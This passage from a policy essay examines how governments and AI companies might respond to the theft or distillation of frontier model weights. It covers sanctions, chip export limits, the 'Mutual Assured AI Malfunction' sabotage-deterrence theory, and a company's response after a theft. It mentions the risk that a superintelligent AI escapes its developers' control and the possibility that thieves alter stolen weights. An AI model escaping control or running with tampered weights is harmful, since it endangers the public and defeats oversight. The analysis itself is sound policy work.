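For these reasons, American lawmakers have tried to punish distillation through trade policy. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which mainly targets distillation despite its name. According to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, it would have the government assess foreign attacks on closed American models and publish a list of the attackers. The government could then impose sanctions on them or add them to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R.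 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost about $35 million through 2031.

The White House issued a memorandum on Chinese distillation the day after the committee's vote (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). But in mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) also argues that existing law probably can't stop distillation on this scale, but recommends changing the bill to protect legitimate research.

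A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, followed in October. It would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. One of its sponsors, Pat Harrigan, fears that China will follow 6 to 12 months behind the United States at 5% to 10% of the cost, then overtake it when American investment falters. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack, which is hard because many developers train on one another's outputs.

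The government has been slower to act against particular companies. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October it had listed no Chinese developer for distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). In November it listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six others in South-East Asia, citing the risk that they would divert advanced chips (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*).

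Putting a company on the US Entity List may not achieve much by itself. The United States listed Z.ai in January 2025, and the company still released the best open-weight hacking model of autumn 2026.

Limits on computing may have more effect. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence before Chinese companies can use large numbers of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to such chips overseas, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai has postponed its next large model, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. But that month it also released a smaller model, which it says matches models three or four times the size, so Chinese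 developers may be responding to the pressure by learning to do more with fewer chips.

The same limits would make it harder for a Chinese company to rent enough chips to sell a stolen model to the public. They would do little to stop an intelligence agency, which needs only hundreds of chips to run its hacking agents. Export rules are unlikely to keep so few chips from a large state.

### Disclosure, sanctions and retaliation

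A government that learns of a theft by another state has to decide whether to accuse that state publicly. An accusation warns other possible victims and makes it easier to respond jointly with allies, but it can expose the spy or intercepted message that revealed the theft.

Sanctions require less proof than a conviction. Officials can put a company on the Entity List if they have reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that it threatens American security or foreign policy. Just Security proposes increasing pressure on distillers in steps, which could also work after a theft of weights. The United States would first put the company on the Entity List, then ban renting it American computing power, and finally freeze its assets and its dealings with Americans. At each step, the government would state what the company had to do to get the penalties lifted.

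That last condition is harder to set for stolen weights. When a distiller closes its fake accounts, the victim can see the traffic stop, but the victim can't verify a thief's promise to delete the file. Sanctions would therefore do more to deter future thefts than to reverse one that has already happened.

China could also retaliate. It has already restricted exports of critical minerals, and Just Security notes that the United States has little domestic capacity to separate heavy rare earths, which many electronic and military products need. An American president might decide not to punish a single theft rather than risk a shortage.

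Some evidence suggests that threats can work. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in 2015 it prepared sanctions. That September, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. Security firms saw fewer such break-ins for a while, but by 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the agreement. The agreement also never covered spying for national security, which is how a state would probably justify taking a frontier model.

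The victim's government could try to destroy the stolen copy with a cyberattack. To succeed, it would have to find every copy, including any stored offline. Damaging the computers that run the model is more realistic, but it would only delay the thief, who might respond by attacking the victim's data centres.

### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a theory of deterrence based on sabotage. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI far more capable than people, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it, which might harm everyone.

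The other powers would therefore try to stop the project before it succeeded. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and go as far as bombing data centres if nothing else worked. If each government expects this, none has much to gain from trying to win outright. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, the paper recommends that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and give rivals some way to check what happens inside them.

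If governments deter each other by threatening each other's AI projects, theft and deterrence are difficult to separate. A government has to spy on its rival's project to know when to make a threat, and an intruder who can watch the project may also be able to copy or damage the weights. The victim can't easily tell which the intruder intends. A theft might reassure the thief that it won't fall behind, but it would give the victim a new project to worry about.

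The theory also complicates the case for SL5. If a company shut out every foreign spy, its weights would be protected, but rival governments would have to guess at its progress and would lose their least violent means of sabotage, so a frightened one might consider a missile strike. This risk is a reason to combine strong security with some form of inspection. Weak security could let terrorists and criminals take the weights too, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to keep weights away from such groups.

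The theory has several weaknesses. A government knows when it has been attacked with nuclear weapons, but with AI it would have to strike first, on uncertain evidence, at a project that improves a little every week and may never cross an obvious line. A new training method could also speed up a project without any change visible to satellites.

Sabotage might not work for long either. A developer can keep backups of its weights in several places and move its work to other data centres. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start a war, so the rival might not believe a threat to do so. If it did believe the threat, a false alarm could be catastrophic. A defender of MAIM can answer that sabotage needn't be permanent, because repeated delays may make a bid for dominance unattractive, and that the largest data centres are too big to hide.

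That answer is reasonable for a project that needs hundreds of thousands of chips, but much less convincing for a thief who wants to run one stolen model secretly on a few hundred. MAIM might therefore discourage a state from using stolen weights to race for superintelligence, but would do little to stop the state from stealing them or using them for hacking.

### What the company can still do

The company still has everything the thief took, so it can use the model to learn what the thief is about to learn from it. If the model is good at hacking, the company can use it to search the most widely used software for flaws and report them to the people who can fix them. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing, although no theft had prompted it.

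How much this helps depends on how soon the company notices. If the thief needs a month to get the model running and the company discovers the theft after a week, defenders have about three weeks' head start. If discovery takes 19 months, as it did with Google's files, they have none. Even three weeks is little time for repairs, so the company should begin with flaws that would let an attacker into hospitals, power grids and other essential systems. If a list of unrepaired flaws was stored near the weights, the company should send it to the software's makers the day it discovers the theft.

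Defenders also need to know what the stolen model can do. The company will have unpublished test results, including some from versions without safeguards, that show where the danger is greatest. If the model gives useful help with biological weapons, the company could warn firms that make DNA to order, so that they check their customers more carefully. It makes sense to send the most detailed warnings privately, because from a public one the thief would learn that the company knows about the theft, and everybody else would learn what to ask the model for. But private warnings mostly reach large organisations, and a small hospital would learn of the danger only from a public one.

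The company can release protective tools sooner, such as programs that find and repair flaws or recognise the model's style of attack, without releasing the model. It could also give more defenders supervised access to the model, though each new user adds an account that could be stolen.

The company also has to remove the intruder by replacing passwords and keys and rebuilding any machines the intruder may have controlled. It has to check that its weights are unchanged, because an intruder who could copy the file might also have been able to alter it. Without that check, the company could be defending its customers with a model the thief had altered.
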